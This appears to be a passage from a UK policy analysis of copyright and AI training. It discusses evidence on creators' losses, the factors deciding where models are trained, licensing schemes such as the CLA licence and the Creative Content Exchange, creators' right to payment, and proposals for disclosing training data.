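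Other evidence does not depend on creators' own reports. The research centre CREATe documented cases in which companies used synthetic voices in commercial work instead of hiring actors. The streaming service Deezer counted 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks uploaded a day in January 2026, twice as many as four months earlier and 39% of all its uploads. This measures supply, and uploads that hardly anyone plays take little from musicians. A 2024 study for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, predicted that music and audiovisual creators worldwide would lose €22 billion by 2028. That figure combines losses from unpaid use of their works with losses from competition with AI output.

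Sector totals look much healthier. Auburn (2026) reported in *UK Music Urges Government Action on AI, Brexit and Funding* that UK music contributed a record £8.4 billion in gross value added in 2025. But the total can grow while composers lose commissions, because it also includes live performance. UK Music's chief executive, Tom Kiehl, warned in its *This Is Music 2026* (2026) of financial pressure on the people and businesses that develop new talent.

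Even if the surveys were accurate, they would measure the harm done by AI, not the harm that an exception would add. All these losses happened under the present law, and mostly because of models trained abroad. A photographer who loses a job to an image generator would lose it whether or not the developer could lawfully have trained the model in the UK. Licensed models take work from people too. Officials thought the effect of UK copyright law on AI's ability to replace human labour was "highly uncertain", and might be especially small under the two exceptions.

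The direct threat from an exception would be to licence income. The surveys still help the Committee's case in one way, because if creators are already losing commissions, that is a reason not to take away a new source of income that might partly make up for the loss.

### What decides where developers train models

Supporters of an exception rely on a study by the consultancy Europe Economics and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, most of whose members want an exception. It estimated that the UK would secure $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 with a commercial exception and between $1.9 billion and $3.2 billion without one. In the accompanying survey, 66% of respondents said they would undertake projects elsewhere if other countries protected data mining and the UK did not. The Committee objected that the study left out any cost to the creative industries. Another problem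 is that respondents risked little by telling a lobby group they might take projects elsewhere.

Investment in UK AI companies has continued without a copyright exception. They attracted more than $11 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026, a record for any half-year, according to IT Brief UK's *UK tech sector valued at GBP £1.6 trillion, report finds* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that copyright is stifling AI investment in general. It doesn't refute the estimate, though, because the figure covers a different period and includes firms that never train on scraped works, and an exception might have attracted even more investment.

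Start-ups mostly give reasons other than copyright for considering a move abroad. The UK government cited a 2025 survey by Tech Nation, a network for technology companies, in which about a third of UK AI start-ups were considering relocating. More than 25% gave better funding and a larger market as reasons, and just over 10% mentioned regulation, of which copyright is one part. The Creative Industries Policy and Evidence Centre told the Committee that there was "little evidence that copyright is the main reason" AI firms base key operations elsewhere.

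Companies decide separately where to base themselves and where to train their models, and copyright has more influence over the second decision. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but has trained its frontier models abroad. Officials knew of no frontier training in UK data centres, yet they estimated that people in the UK who develop such models contributed about £2 billion in GVA in 2024. Copyright law may well keep large training runs out of Britain without driving away much of the skilled work.

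The UK's share of the world's notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and to zero in 2025. Officials thought copyright was probably one barrier, along with energy costs and access to computing power. Copyright law already had no exception for commercial data mining at the start of that period, so the law alone can't explain the fall. It may have mattered more once developers began to need billions of works.

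Officials also noted that the worldwide market for training datasets was worth only about 1% of global AI investment in 2024. The share is low partly because developers took so much of their data without paying, so it cannot be used to estimate what a fully licensed dataset would cost.

Academic studies have not settled how changing copyright law would affect innovation. One found that technology and hardware firms spend 5.25% more on research and development in countries with fair use laws, and another linked broader exceptions to more AI patents and more new AI organisations. But countries with flexible copyright laws also differ from others in many other ways. The United States, for example, has fair use but also far more venture capital. In a theoretical model by Yang and Zhang, lenient copyright improves AI models while existing material is abundant, but slows later progress when material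 is scarce, because fewer people create anything new.

*Code, capital, and clusters* (2026), a Cambridge study of UK AI firms from 2000 to 2024, found that a firm's size and its degree of specialisation in AI were the primary drivers of revenue. Of the firms studied, 41.3% were in London. The study cannot isolate the effect of copyright law because all the firms were subject to the same rules.

### Measurements that could change the decision

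The most useful missing figure is how much British rightsholders earn, or could soon earn, from licensing works on the open web, because an exception would have little effect on the price of a private archive that developers cannot reach without permission. The economic case against an exception is much weaker if income from open web material is close to zero and likely to stay there, but an exception would be expensive if that income is growing fast. The UK government has commissioned research on how creative businesses deal with AI licensing, and plans to use it to build a framework for quantifying the effects of reform.

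Ministers also need evidence of what developers do, rather than what they say they would do. Researchers could check whether training moved to Singapore, Japan and the EU after they introduced copyright exceptions, and whether it moved there faster than to similar countries that did not change their law. They should study fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, separately because small British firms may find it hard to move that work abroad. Officials planned to collect evidence on fine-tuning through the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, an annual series that now runs to 2025.

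Researchers could follow the same creators' earnings over several years and compare work that AI imitates easily with work that it does not. That would show how much AI has cost them, though it would be more useful for deciding on support or compensation than on a copyright exception.

The government also promised to track copyright as a barrier to AI adoption. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October, drew on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between 7 January and 21 April. Ministers published the impact assessment when most of that period had passed, so there was little chance to redesign the survey to fill the assessment's gaps. Such a survey can measure how many firms regard copyright as an obstacle, but not how many would use more AI if Parliament removed that obstacle.

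## Licences and payment for creators

It is hard to know how much British rightsholders earn from AI licences, partly because many of the contracts are secret. Tom West runs Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which represents publishers in collective licensing. He said in March 2026 that a lot of deals were happening under non-disclosure agreements (Tobitt, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, 2026). Still, the announced deals and the evidence to the Committee give a fair idea of who buys licences and where the money goes.

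### Direct and collective licences

A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise infringe copyright. For a direct licence, the developer negotiates with whoever owns the rights. They agree which works the licence covers, how long it lasts, what it costs, and whether the developer may use the works to train a model, fine-tune one, or look up passages to answer users' questions. The owner then sends the files or gives access to them, and the developer pays.

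AI companies pay for licences in very different ways. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that campaigns for creators' rights in AI, gave two examples in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). The publisher HarperCollins had licensed books to AI companies for a flat $5,000 each. Stability AI, where Newton-Rex used to work, had licensed 800,000 songs from an audio company in return for a share of revenue, which pays well only if the product sells.

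A collective licence lets a customer use many rightsholders' works without negotiating with each of them. The rightsholders authorise a collective management organisation (CMO) to license their works, often through a blanket licence that covers everything it represents. The CMO collects the fee, deducts its costs and divides the rest among the rightsholders. For example, a company whose staff copy magazine articles can buy one licence from the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) instead of writing to every magazine. The CLA passes the money to four member organisations, which pay the authors, publishers and visual artists they represent.

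### The market so far

CREATe, the Glasgow research centre, had recorded 120 agreements between rightsholders and AI developers worldwide by December 2025, according to the Committee. The rightsholders included publishers, database providers, image libraries and media companies. Universal Music Group had made a deal with the AI music service Udio, and Warner Music Group with Udio's competitor Suno. Antony Walker of techUK pointed out that most of the announced deals were direct agreements between US firms. The count excludes secret deals and treats a contract for one magazine the same as a contract for a record company's whole catalogue.

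Since then, companies have kept signing deals and suing each other. In October 2026 the British newspaper group Reach and the broadcaster CNN became Google's latest AI news partners, while USA Today Co sued OpenAI, according to Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026). Newton-Rex told the Committee that he had seen the most demand for licences in music, partly because record labels are famous for suing and often win. If fear of lawsuits drives demand, most of the money will go to owners who can afford to sue. The visual artists represented by the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS) earn about £12,500 a year on average.

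Developers mostly pay for material they can't easily get otherwise. Scraped data is often inaccurate, and most deals so far seem to have been for high-quality data for fine-tuning or retrieval. techUK mentioned paywalled and archived content in particular. Roxanne Carter of Google thought that training on freely available web content should need no licence, but she saw a market developing for archives, specialised datasets and material whose owners had opted out.

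Technology companies argued that a copyright exception would lead to more licensing in the UK by making clear when a developer needs a licence and by bringing more AI training to the country. The Committee saw no reason to expect more deals, because the archives and paywalled articles that developers already pay for would fall outside a broad exception anyway.

I think the Committee was right about this, and Carter's evidence shows why it matters so much to individuals. A newspaper has a paywall and can sell developers its archive, but a photographer whose whole portfolio is on a public website can sell them only permission, which Google does not think it needs.

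### Why small creators are left out

One reason is the cost of making deals. Microsoft told the Committee that developers train high-performing models on the equivalent of tens of billions of news articles, and that nobody actively manages most copyright material. Copyright arises without registration, so developers have no list of owners to consult.

If a developer paid a penny for each of ten billion articles, the total would be £100 million. A large company could afford that, but contacting all the owners separately would cost far more. A freelance journalist who had written 500 of the articles would receive £5. A collective licence would remove most of the cost of finding and paying that journalist, but it would not increase the £5. A blanket licence for a very large model may therefore be fairer to small creators than no payment, but still provide little income. Licences for specialised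 models, which need fewer and better works, could pay more for each work.

Representatives of creators and technology companies each told the Committee that the other side was reluctant to make deals. Isabelle Doran of the Association of Photographers said that "big tech will not come to the table". Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition said that some smaller rightsholders had turned down start-ups to hold out for deals with the developers of large models. techUK said that small developers cannot meet the demands of large content owners, and that developers often overlook small collections.

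Newton-Rex thought these practical difficulties were mostly an excuse. He told the Committee that licensing was "a solved problem" and that AI companies simply did not want to pay. He knew of investors who had refused to fund companies because they licensed their training data and so had higher costs than competitors that did not. This competitive pressure is a better explanation than bad faith alone, because even a founder who wants to pay is at a disadvantage while competitors train for free.

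Another reason is that a deal for content does not necessarily pay the person who made it. Reema Selhi of DACS gave the example of the image library Getty Images, which agreed to give the AI company Perplexity access to good-quality pictures and the data describing them. She distinguished this from a copyright licence. A company can sell access to files it holds even if someone else owns the copyright. DACS also tried to sell access to its collection of about 200,000 images, some of which are not available anywhere else, but no AI company would pay. Selhi thought this was because the companies could probably get similar content for free.

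Selhi's distinction is useful but not absolute, because one contract can cover both access and copyright, and an image library may owe its photographers a share. Getty announced a display agreement with OpenAI in June 2026. The name suggests that OpenAI may show the pictures to users rather than train on them. Gould (2026) wrote in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that the deal raised questions about the fair treatment of artists.

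Creators seem willing to license their work for AI training if they are paid. DACS surveyed 1,000 artists, and 84% said they would license their work for payment. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which pays authors their share of collective licence fees, also ran a survey, and Publishers Weekly reported that about 81% of respondents said they would welcome a collective licence. But Selhi did not say how DACS had chosen the artists or whether it had suggested a fee, and an artist who would accept £500 might well refuse £5. Both organisations would also have a role in collecting the money. The 84% does not show enthusiasm for AI, since many of the artists were very concerned about developers using their work without permission.

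### Where the money stops

A creator may get nothing even when a developer pays for their work. Creators in film and television often have to "assign all of their exclusive rights to the producer or distributor", according to Directors UK and the British Equity Collecting Society (BECS), collective management organisations for directors and audiovisual performers.

Suppose a screenwriter sells a script to a production company and assigns it the copyright. Years later, the company licenses 200 scripts, including this one, to an AI developer for £1 million, or £5,000 a script. The developer has done everything supporters of licensing want by asking the owner for permission and paying. But the screenwriter receives a share only if the original contract provides for one, and perhaps nobody had thought of licensing scripts to AI companies when they signed it. The screenwriter also can't refuse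 the deal, because the company owns the copyright.

Stronger copyright would not solve this. Even if ministers ruled out an exception and the price of scripts doubled, all £10,000 would go to the production company and none to the screenwriter.

Book authors often keep their copyright, but they can have a similar problem with their publishers. The Society of Authors told the Committee that some authors' works had been included in AI licensing deals without anyone telling them who had used the works or how. It argued that AI training is a new right, which belongs to the author unless the author grants it, and that publishers should take no more than an agent would for arranging the licence. On a $5,000 fee, an equal split would give the author $2,500, while an agent's commission of 15% would leave them $4,250.

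### A payment that creators could not sign away

Directors UK and BECS asked for a law giving creators an "unwaivable right to equitable remuneration", meaning a right to fair payment that they could not give up in a contract. AI developers would pay, and CMOs would have to collect the money. A screenwriter who had sold the copyright in a script still could not stop the production company from licensing it, but would keep a right to payment.

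The paper *Copyright and AI in the UK* instead proposes giving authors, artists and performers a share of the licence fees that AI developers negotiate with intermediaries such as publishers. In the screenwriter's case, the production company would have to share the £5,000. Under the plan from Directors UK and BECS, the developer would owe the screenwriter a separate payment.

The shared fee would be easier for developers to accept because it would not directly add to their costs. But creators would be paid only if a developer had made a deal, so the photographer with the public website would get nothing. If Parliament wrote the law that way, a separate payment could go to that photographer too, even where an exception let developers copy the work without permission. For licensed works, the separate payment might add little to developers' costs, because a developer that knew it had to pay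 the screenwriter could offer the production company less.

UK law already has a right of this kind for rentals. Under section 93B of the 1988 Act, a screenwriter who transfers the right to rent out copies of a film to its producer keeps a right to equitable remuneration that no contract can remove. However, a single payment at the time of the transfer can be enough, so a producer can treat part of the original fee as the remuneration. If Parliament copied that rule for AI, the screenwriter might be no better off.

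The Committee asked the government to make sure that money from AI licences reached individual creators. It cautiously suggested that this "could include exploring" an unwaivable right to equitable remuneration, with compulsory collection by collective management organisations (CMOs). The right might cover the use of works and performances in training and, where appropriate, in AI output. The Committee also wanted support for payment schemes with proper audits, so that creators could check what they were owed. It asked ministers to find out whether CMOs had enough resources to develop new licences, and to help them if they did not.

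### The government's answer

The Committee had also asked ministers to state publicly and soon that they expected commercial AI developers operating in the UK to obtain licences when training on copyright works. Slaughter and May noted that the Response did not include this statement. Ministers said only that developers "must" get permission unless an exception applies, and that licensing was important to ensure that creators are paid.

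The Committee wanted ministers to say what they expected of developers while the legal arguments continued. The government's sentence uses the stronger-sounding "must" instead of "expect", but it requires less of developers because it restates the law. A developer that trains abroad, or believes that an exception covers its training, could agree with it.

Ministers also said they did not intend to intervene in the licensing market at this stage. Many rightsholders had not asked them to. Selhi said licensing for traditional media had not needed much government intervention. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association told the Committee that the government did not necessarily need to create the market, but "they need to create the conditions for the market to develop". Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, had described the government's role in similar terms.

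The main disagreement is over what those conditions are. For rightsholders, the most important were a promise not to introduce a copyright exception and rules requiring developers to disclose their training material. Without these, leaving the market alone favours developers that train on copyrighted work without paying.

Neither Slaughter and May nor Wiggin mentions a specific government answer on equitable remuneration or help for CMOs. A new right to payment would almost certainly need legislation, and Berry Smith reported that the government had no current plans to amend copyright law.

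Ministers offered a working group on independent and smaller creative organisations, which Wiggin expected to start work within months. Slaughter and May described the group as a way to support individual rightsholders too. Whether it supports individuals matters to a screenwriter, because the group could help a small production company sell its scripts to AI developers without the screenwriter receiving anything.

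Creators' organisations have acted without waiting for the group. In October 2026 Anna Ganley, who runs the Society of Authors, joined other groups in launching a charter on generative AI "in the vacuum of any meaningful policy from governments", as Albanese reported in *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global 'Charter'* (2026). She was talking about governments in general, but she probably would not have said this if the British government had already given authors much help.

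### The Copyright Licensing Agency's AI licence

Rightsholders have themselves started to build a collective licence for AI training. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) first planned to launch one in the third quarter of 2025. By the end of that year, it was planning an opt-in licence for text in 2026.

In March 2026 PLS began asking publishers to opt in to the scheme. Book, magazine, news and academic publishers of any size can take part and choose which content to include. The CLA had built an online store for the material and begun early discussions with AI companies. Wiggin explained that the scheme is voluntary and works much like existing collective licences, alongside any direct deals publishers make.

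The CLA now advertises the licence for training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and says it will indemnify customers. It does not name any AI developer that has bought the licence.

West gave Tobitt three reasons why large AI companies would want it: publishers are getting better at blocking crawlers, the number of copyright lawsuits keeps growing, and AI companies are realising that they need people to keep producing good material. I find the last reason the least convincing, because a developer that pays nothing can benefit just as much from writers whom its competitors keep in business. The other two depend on how well blocking works and on what the courts decide.

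Smaller customers may be more promising. Serena Dederding, the CLA's general counsel, told the Committee that businesses wanted good original content to train small language models for their own use, and that they worried about complying with copyright law. That worry should make them easier to persuade to buy a licence.

The new licence covers only text. DACS and PICSEL, the CLA's two members for visual artists, had not joined by December 2025. A picture in a training set might come from a book cover, a website or a visitor's photograph of a gallery wall, and the two organisations could not work out what to license without knowing the source. Developers therefore need to disclose their sources before visual artists can be paid properly through a collective licence.

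This licence is separate from the CLA's other AI permissions. In 2024 the CLA introduced a licence for commercial text and data mining, and PLS consulted on letting businesses and public bodies copy licensed material into prompts for AI tools. In July 2026 PLS was consulting on similar permissions for schools and universities, which would not cover training or fine-tuning, according to ALPSP (2026), an association of scholarly publishers. PLS also asked whether publishers should take part by default, which suggests that even some rightsholders' organisations see the appeal of an opt-out when it comes with payment.

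Other countries are interested in collective licensing too. On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to make voluntary collective licences easier, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026).

### The Creative Content Exchange

In June 2025 the government promised to set up the Creative Content Exchange (CCE), an online marketplace where AI companies and others could license digitised cultural and creative material. The Natural History Museum is developing it with the culture department and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder.

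Harbr Group won the £500,000 contract for the platform, according to Stotles' *Creative Content Exchange Platform*. The museum published the award notice, *Creative Content Exchange Platform* (2026), on 4 February. By then the government had named 12 cultural organisations for the pilot, including the museum, as the Museums Association reported in *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026).

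The Natural History Museum's *Agreement for Participation in the Creative Content Exchange Project* (2026), a standard contract for organisations that supply content, explains how a sale works:

1. The provider makes sure that it has all the necessary rights, at its own expense, and pays any fees it owes to CMOs.
2. It uploads the material or connects its own collection to the platform.
3. The museum decides which businesses and institutions may use the platform. They can look at samples before they buy.
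4. The provider decides whether to sell to each customer. It must have a good reason to refuse, and has to discuss a refusal with the museum first.
5. The provider and customer sign a licence. The provider sets the terms, sends the invoice and collects the money.

The CCE mainly helps buyers and sellers find each other, and each sale is still a direct licence between them. UKRI's *Creative Content Exchange* promises "clear, standardised licensing terms", but under the pilot contract each provider sets its own. If every museum uses different terms, a start-up that wants pictures from ten museums could still have to negotiate ten licences.

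Supporters hope the CCE will give developers access to material they cannot use now. Pinsent Masons (2026) thought it could give developers the high-quality data they want while making sure creators receive fair pay. Meta liked the idea of voluntary licences for datasets that reflect British culture. The Independent Society of Musicians thought the CCE could be useful if it worked with CMOs and checked how developers used the material.

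Newton-Rex called the CCE "a solution in search of a problem and a total waste of time". He named several private marketplaces that already license content to AI companies, including TollBit and Created by Humans, and thought a government one would only confuse matters. He worried more that ministers might allow AI companies to train on whatever they liked, then point to the CCE as proof that they supported licensing.

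Newton-Rex may have underestimated how much work museums need to do before they can sell anything. They have to establish who owns the rights in old material, describe it properly and decide what to charge. Until then, neither a public nor a private marketplace can do much for them. UKRI has offered grants of up to £125,000 for this work in its *R&D MAP Creative Content Exchange pilot*. But grants could have paid for the same preparation without a new government platform, so his point about duplication still partly holds.

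Nothing in the pilot contract supports his political worry. Providers must clear the rights before they offer a work, which is the opposite of an opt-out. But ministers could still use the CCE as an excuse later, and they have not ruled out an exception. The Committee welcomed the pilot but warned that it could not settle whether developers should pay for works they use in training. It asked the government not to rely on a single marketplace, and to make sure any marketplace it supported worked for individual rightsholders and small AI firms.

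The pilot does little for individual creators so far, because UKRI aimed the grants at large cultural organisations such as galleries, libraries, archives and museums. A photographer whose pictures are in a museum's collection might be paid when the museum clears the rights, but one whose pictures are only on a public website would not.

The CCE was still at an early stage in 2026. SXSW London's *Creative Content Exchange* described a "small, closed pilot" and promised a demonstration of a test version. Applications for the grants closed on 30 June. Recipients should have their content on the platform by 30 April 2027, and the pilot runs until the middle of that year. Providers pay no fee for now, but UKRI wants the marketplace to cover its own costs by 2030, so it will presumably have to start charging providers, customers or both.

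## Disclosure of what AI models were trained on

A rightsholder who wants to sue an AI developer, or sell it a licence, first has to know whether the developer used her work. UK law does not require developers to publish this, and many disclose little. If she sues, she has to prove the copying. She may get the developer's records once the case is under way, but by then she has paid lawyers to bring a claim that may have no basis. The UK government acknowledged that getting information this way can be expensive for both sides, particularly for individuals and small firms.

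A lack of disclosure also makes licences harder to negotiate. Reema Selhi of DACS told the Committee that rightsholders need information to know "what we are licensing and what the value of that licence is". A developer that has already copied a work without anyone noticing has little reason to pay for it. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained called required disclosure "the single most important and impactful thing" the government could do to support licensing.

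Over 90% of those who answered the relevant question in the government's consultation agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material. The dispute is about how much detail developers should give, to whom, and whether the law should require disclosure.

### What a novelist could learn

Newton-Rex told the UK Parliament in evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on 7,087 books from Smashwords, a website for self-published e-books. Suppose a developer did the same today, and a novelist who had published on the site wanted to know whether it had trained on her book.

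The least detailed form of disclosure is a general summary, which California has required since January 2026. Developers of generative AI there must publish a "high-level summary of datasets", including their sources or owners and whether they contain copyright material. If the summary mentioned only a collection of English-language books, some of them in copyright, a novelist would learn only that her book might be among them. If it named a public dataset that she could download, she could search it for her book.

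A list of web domains would show her that the developer had copied material from Smashwords, but not which books. If the site offered 100,000 books and the developer took 7,087, the chance that it took hers would be about 7%. That might justify a letter to the developer, but probably not a lawsuit. The list would help even less if the developer had copied her book from a pirate site she had never heard of.

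If a developer disclosed a list of the works it trained on, a writer could search it for her book. A match would be good evidence of copying, and a collective management organisation could check thousands of members' books at once. But finding no match would not prove that the developer had left her book out, because the file might have a meaningless name. The News Media Association wanted developers to disclose standard identifiers and publishers' names as well as file names, which would make missed matches less common.

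The fourth possibility is a confidential filing to a regulator. The novelist couldn't see the filing, but she could ask the regulator whether the developer had used her book. The regulator could answer only if it had the power to demand the underlying records or if the filing listed individual works.

These levels can be combined. Some respondents to the consultation proposed a public list of datasets, with details of individual works available on request to rightsholders checking for a specific breach. They compared this to a subject access request, which people use to find out what personal data an organisation holds about them.

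DACS and PICSEL, which represent visual artists, worked with a think tank on a more ambitious disclosure scheme. Developers would publish information about each work, the legal basis for using each dataset, the region where training took place, and each source's percentage contribution to the training. The percentages would be useful for setting a price, but competitors would also learn a good deal from them about how the developer had built its model.

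### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of what the model was trained on. General-purpose models can do many tasks, and include those behind popular chatbots. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" to help copyright owners and others exercise their rights, but it does not have to list individual works. Providers must publish it on their websites and wherever they distribute the model.

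The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, published a template in July 2025. It asks for:

- the types of training data, such as text or video, with the amount of each, the languages and when the provider acquired it;
- the main public datasets, with a link or other identifier for each large one;
- the crawlers that the provider used, their purpose and what they collected;
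- whether the provider used data from its own customers or data generated by AI;
- how the provider dealt with opt-outs and removed illegal material.

Providers do not have to reveal trade secrets.

A separate, voluntary code of practice helps companies comply with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The code includes a model documentation form, on which companies record how they trained the model, what types of data and how many items they used, and whether the data came from crawling, public datasets or licences. The form is for the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build products on the model, which must all keep the information confidential.

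The form does not list individual works, so an official with only the completed form could tell the novelist that the developer had crawled the web for text, but not whether it had copied her book.

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could engage with them only informally. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models and require changes (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Enforcement covers copyright policies and training summaries (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until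 August 2027 to comply, according to Compliance Hub.

Anyone can now use an online tool to report a suspected breach to the AI Office, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The novelist could complain if a developer published no summary or a very vague one. If her complaint succeeded, she would get a better summary, but it would not list the books used.

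Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The office has started to use its powers, but copyright may not be its priority. The European Commission called technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and said that those held before August were about the systemic risks of the most advanced models.

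Most of the evidence on how well the EU system works is opinion given before enforcement began. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition told the Committee that the summaries lack "any granularity that would be useful to rightsholders". Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association thought a summary "could get you to a good answer", but said the EU was "really struggling" to implement it. CREATe, the Glasgow research centre, called the template promising but wanted the EU to settle the level of detail with industry.

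The template does not require AI developers to list individual works, which supports the coalition's criticism. It is much less clear whether the summaries help anyone in practice. The Committee's chapter on transparency gives no example of a creator who had used an EU summary to win a case or obtain a licence, but the system was only a few months old when the Committee took evidence.

### The Committee's scheme

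The Committee asked the government to work with other countries to develop a framework for reporting on training data that would go further than the EU's summaries. Large AI developers would have a statutory duty to report. A regulator would set standard formats, check that developers complied and take action against those that did not. Smaller British firms would have lighter obligations.

The Committee also asked ministers to explore having commercial developers confidentially give a regulator more detail than they published. It thought rightsholders could then ask the regulator whether a developer had used their work, without the developer having to publish its whole dataset. This is a sensible compromise, but the Committee modelled it on the EU documentation form, which would not show whether a developer had used a particular novel. A British version would need records of individual works,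 or a regulator with the power to search developers' datasets.

The Committee did not define a "large" developer, and it wanted the government to agree with AI firms and rightsholders how detailed the disclosures should be. It also did not choose a regulator. Liz Kendall, the Science Secretary, had suggested that Ofcom, the communications regulator, might not have the resources. The Committee pointed out that in 2023 Lord Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended that the Intellectual Property Office coordinate intelligence on systematic copyright infringement by AI.

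The British Copyright Council, an umbrella body for rightsholders' organisations, proposed a method that would rely less on a regulator. Developers would publish a report on their use of copyright works. If a developer failed to do so, a court would presume that it had used the claimant's work unless the developer could prove otherwise, which would be hard to do without disclosing its records.

This would give developers a strong reason to publish something. It also fits CREATe's advice to explore duties that private parties can enforce, because regulators bring bureaucracy and cost. But the novelist would still need the money to sue, and a developer might avoid the presumption by publishing a vague report. The Committee described the proposal but did not adopt it.

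### The developers' objections

Technology companies told the Committee that they could provide general summaries but not detailed lists. Roxanne Carter of Google said that listing every web address would be "too vast, even for Google" and would amount to a request to "summarise the internet".

It is probably much harder to identify the works at each web address and their owners than to store the list of addresses. Ten billion addresses of 100 characters each would take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But a single page may contain an article, a photograph and a song lyric, each with a different owner. The Startup Coalition told the government that software could not identify works accurately enough without people checking the results, and that start-ups could not afford those checks.

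The novelist needs a searchable record of what the developer copied, but she does not need the developer to work out who owns her book. Dr Andres Guadamuz of the University of Sussex told the Committee that disclosing every page would be "technically demanding", but that developers could feasibly keep records of their sources. Newton-Rex said "there is no extra process", because AI companies would typically have detailed records already. If he is right, the additional cost is mainly making the records searchable and answering queries.

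Industry opinion varies more than Carter's evidence suggests. techUK expected detailed reporting to be expensive, but acknowledged that a minority of its members thought it need not be if the rules were well designed. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, told the government that good documentation is not an undue burden with the right tools, and that the best-documented datasets on its platform are also the most downloaded. However, people who share datasets openly want others to know what is in them, which may not be true of a company that has scraped billions of pages for its own use.

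The risk of revealing trade secrets is a more serious objection. OpenAI told the Committee that developers invest heavily in refining their data, and that publishing lists of works or web addresses would change how companies compete. Google warned that detailed disclosure could help people attack its models. For example, someone who knew which sites a developer relied on might plant misleading text there before the next crawl.

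Confidential filings would largely address both concerns, but they would not make disclosure much cheaper, because a developer needs the same records whether the public or a regulator reads them. To limit costs, the Committee proposed keeping the duties proportionate and making them lighter for small firms. It was "persuaded" that a solution acceptable to both sides was feasible, but did not estimate its cost.

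Some witnesses doubted that detailed lists would help creators. techUK said that very long disclosures could make it harder for small rightsholders to check what developers had used, though a search tool would mostly solve that. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition asked what the point of transparency was if it could not lead to payment for each individual. Many creators would earn very little from a licence for a large model, but they might still want to know whether a developer had ignored their opt-out or used a pirated copy. A collective licence is also easier to sell when the buyer cannot deny using the works.

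### Best practice or a legal duty

Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, had given the Committee reason to expect legislation. She said the government had an important role in requiring transparency, because industry could not do this alone. She and Kendall also suggested they were willing to consider confidential filings.

The Response was more cautious and did not commit to a statutory duty. Ministers agreed that developers should be more open, but noted disagreement about how much detail to require, according to Slaughter and May. They said they would monitor the effects of rules in the EU and elsewhere, and cover best practice on disclosure in their review of creators' controls. They were concerned that disclosure could be costly for smaller companies or push training overseas, according to the Society for Computers and Law.

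The cost to smaller companies is a weak argument against the Committee's scheme, because the Committee aimed it at large developers and promised gentler treatment for small British ones. The risk of driving training abroad is a stronger argument, but it depends on whether the disclosure duty would apply to every model sold in the UK or only to those trained in the country.

Ministers have a good reason to watch the EU. Providers publish online the summaries the EU requires, so a British novelist can read them without a British law. A UK duty that copied the EU's would cost companies already selling in Europe very little, but she would learn almost nothing new about their models from it. The case for a British law therefore depends on requiring more detail, which most developers oppose.

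In her statement for the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Baroness Keeley objected that best practice alone "will not promote licensing, drive compliance or enable robust enforcement". She wanted a mandatory framework that would put developers on an equal footing.

The government's own March report supports her on this. In it, the government noted that developers may expect to be at a disadvantage if they disclose information and their competitors do not. A company that publishes a list of the books it copied gives their authors evidence to use in court, which a competitor can avoid by disclosing nothing. The companies most exposed to such claims therefore have the least reason to disclose voluntarily.

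Voluntary disclosure has had some success where it places little burden on developers. Most major AI companies publish information about their crawlers, which lets website owners identify and block them. OpenAI told the Committee that AI firms already provide "significant insights" through documents such as model cards, which describe how a model works and how its developer tested it. But a novelist cannot find out from crawler information or model cards whether a developer used her book.

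Dr Alina Trapova of University College London had been "very sceptical" of the EU's code of practice, but told the Committee that AI companies appeared to be adhering to it. Professor Eleonora Rosati of Stockholm University was more critical, saying that "a voluntary obligation is no obligation". Trapova's observation gives little support to the UK government's voluntary approach, because companies sign the EU code to show that they comply with a binding law, and British best practice would have no such law behind it.

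Best practice could still help prepare for a legal requirement. If developers and rightsholders agreed on a format, Parliament could later make it compulsory, and ministers said in March that the work would inform any future legislation. But developers that expect the law to set a weaker standard have a reason not to agree to a stronger one.

Ministers have kept to this position when asked about a legal duty. In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked whether copyright law could work effectively for AI training without mandatory transparency. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that greater transparency would help rightsholders enforce their rights, and referred to the planned work on best practice. She did not say whether the law could work without mandatory transparency.

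The next day, Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* was published on Parliament's website. It called for a statutory duty to disclose the works used in training, in enough detail for creators to identify their own. In August it passed 10,000 signatures, the threshold for a government reply, and by the end of the month it had 10,463. Parliament considers a petition for debate at 100,000.

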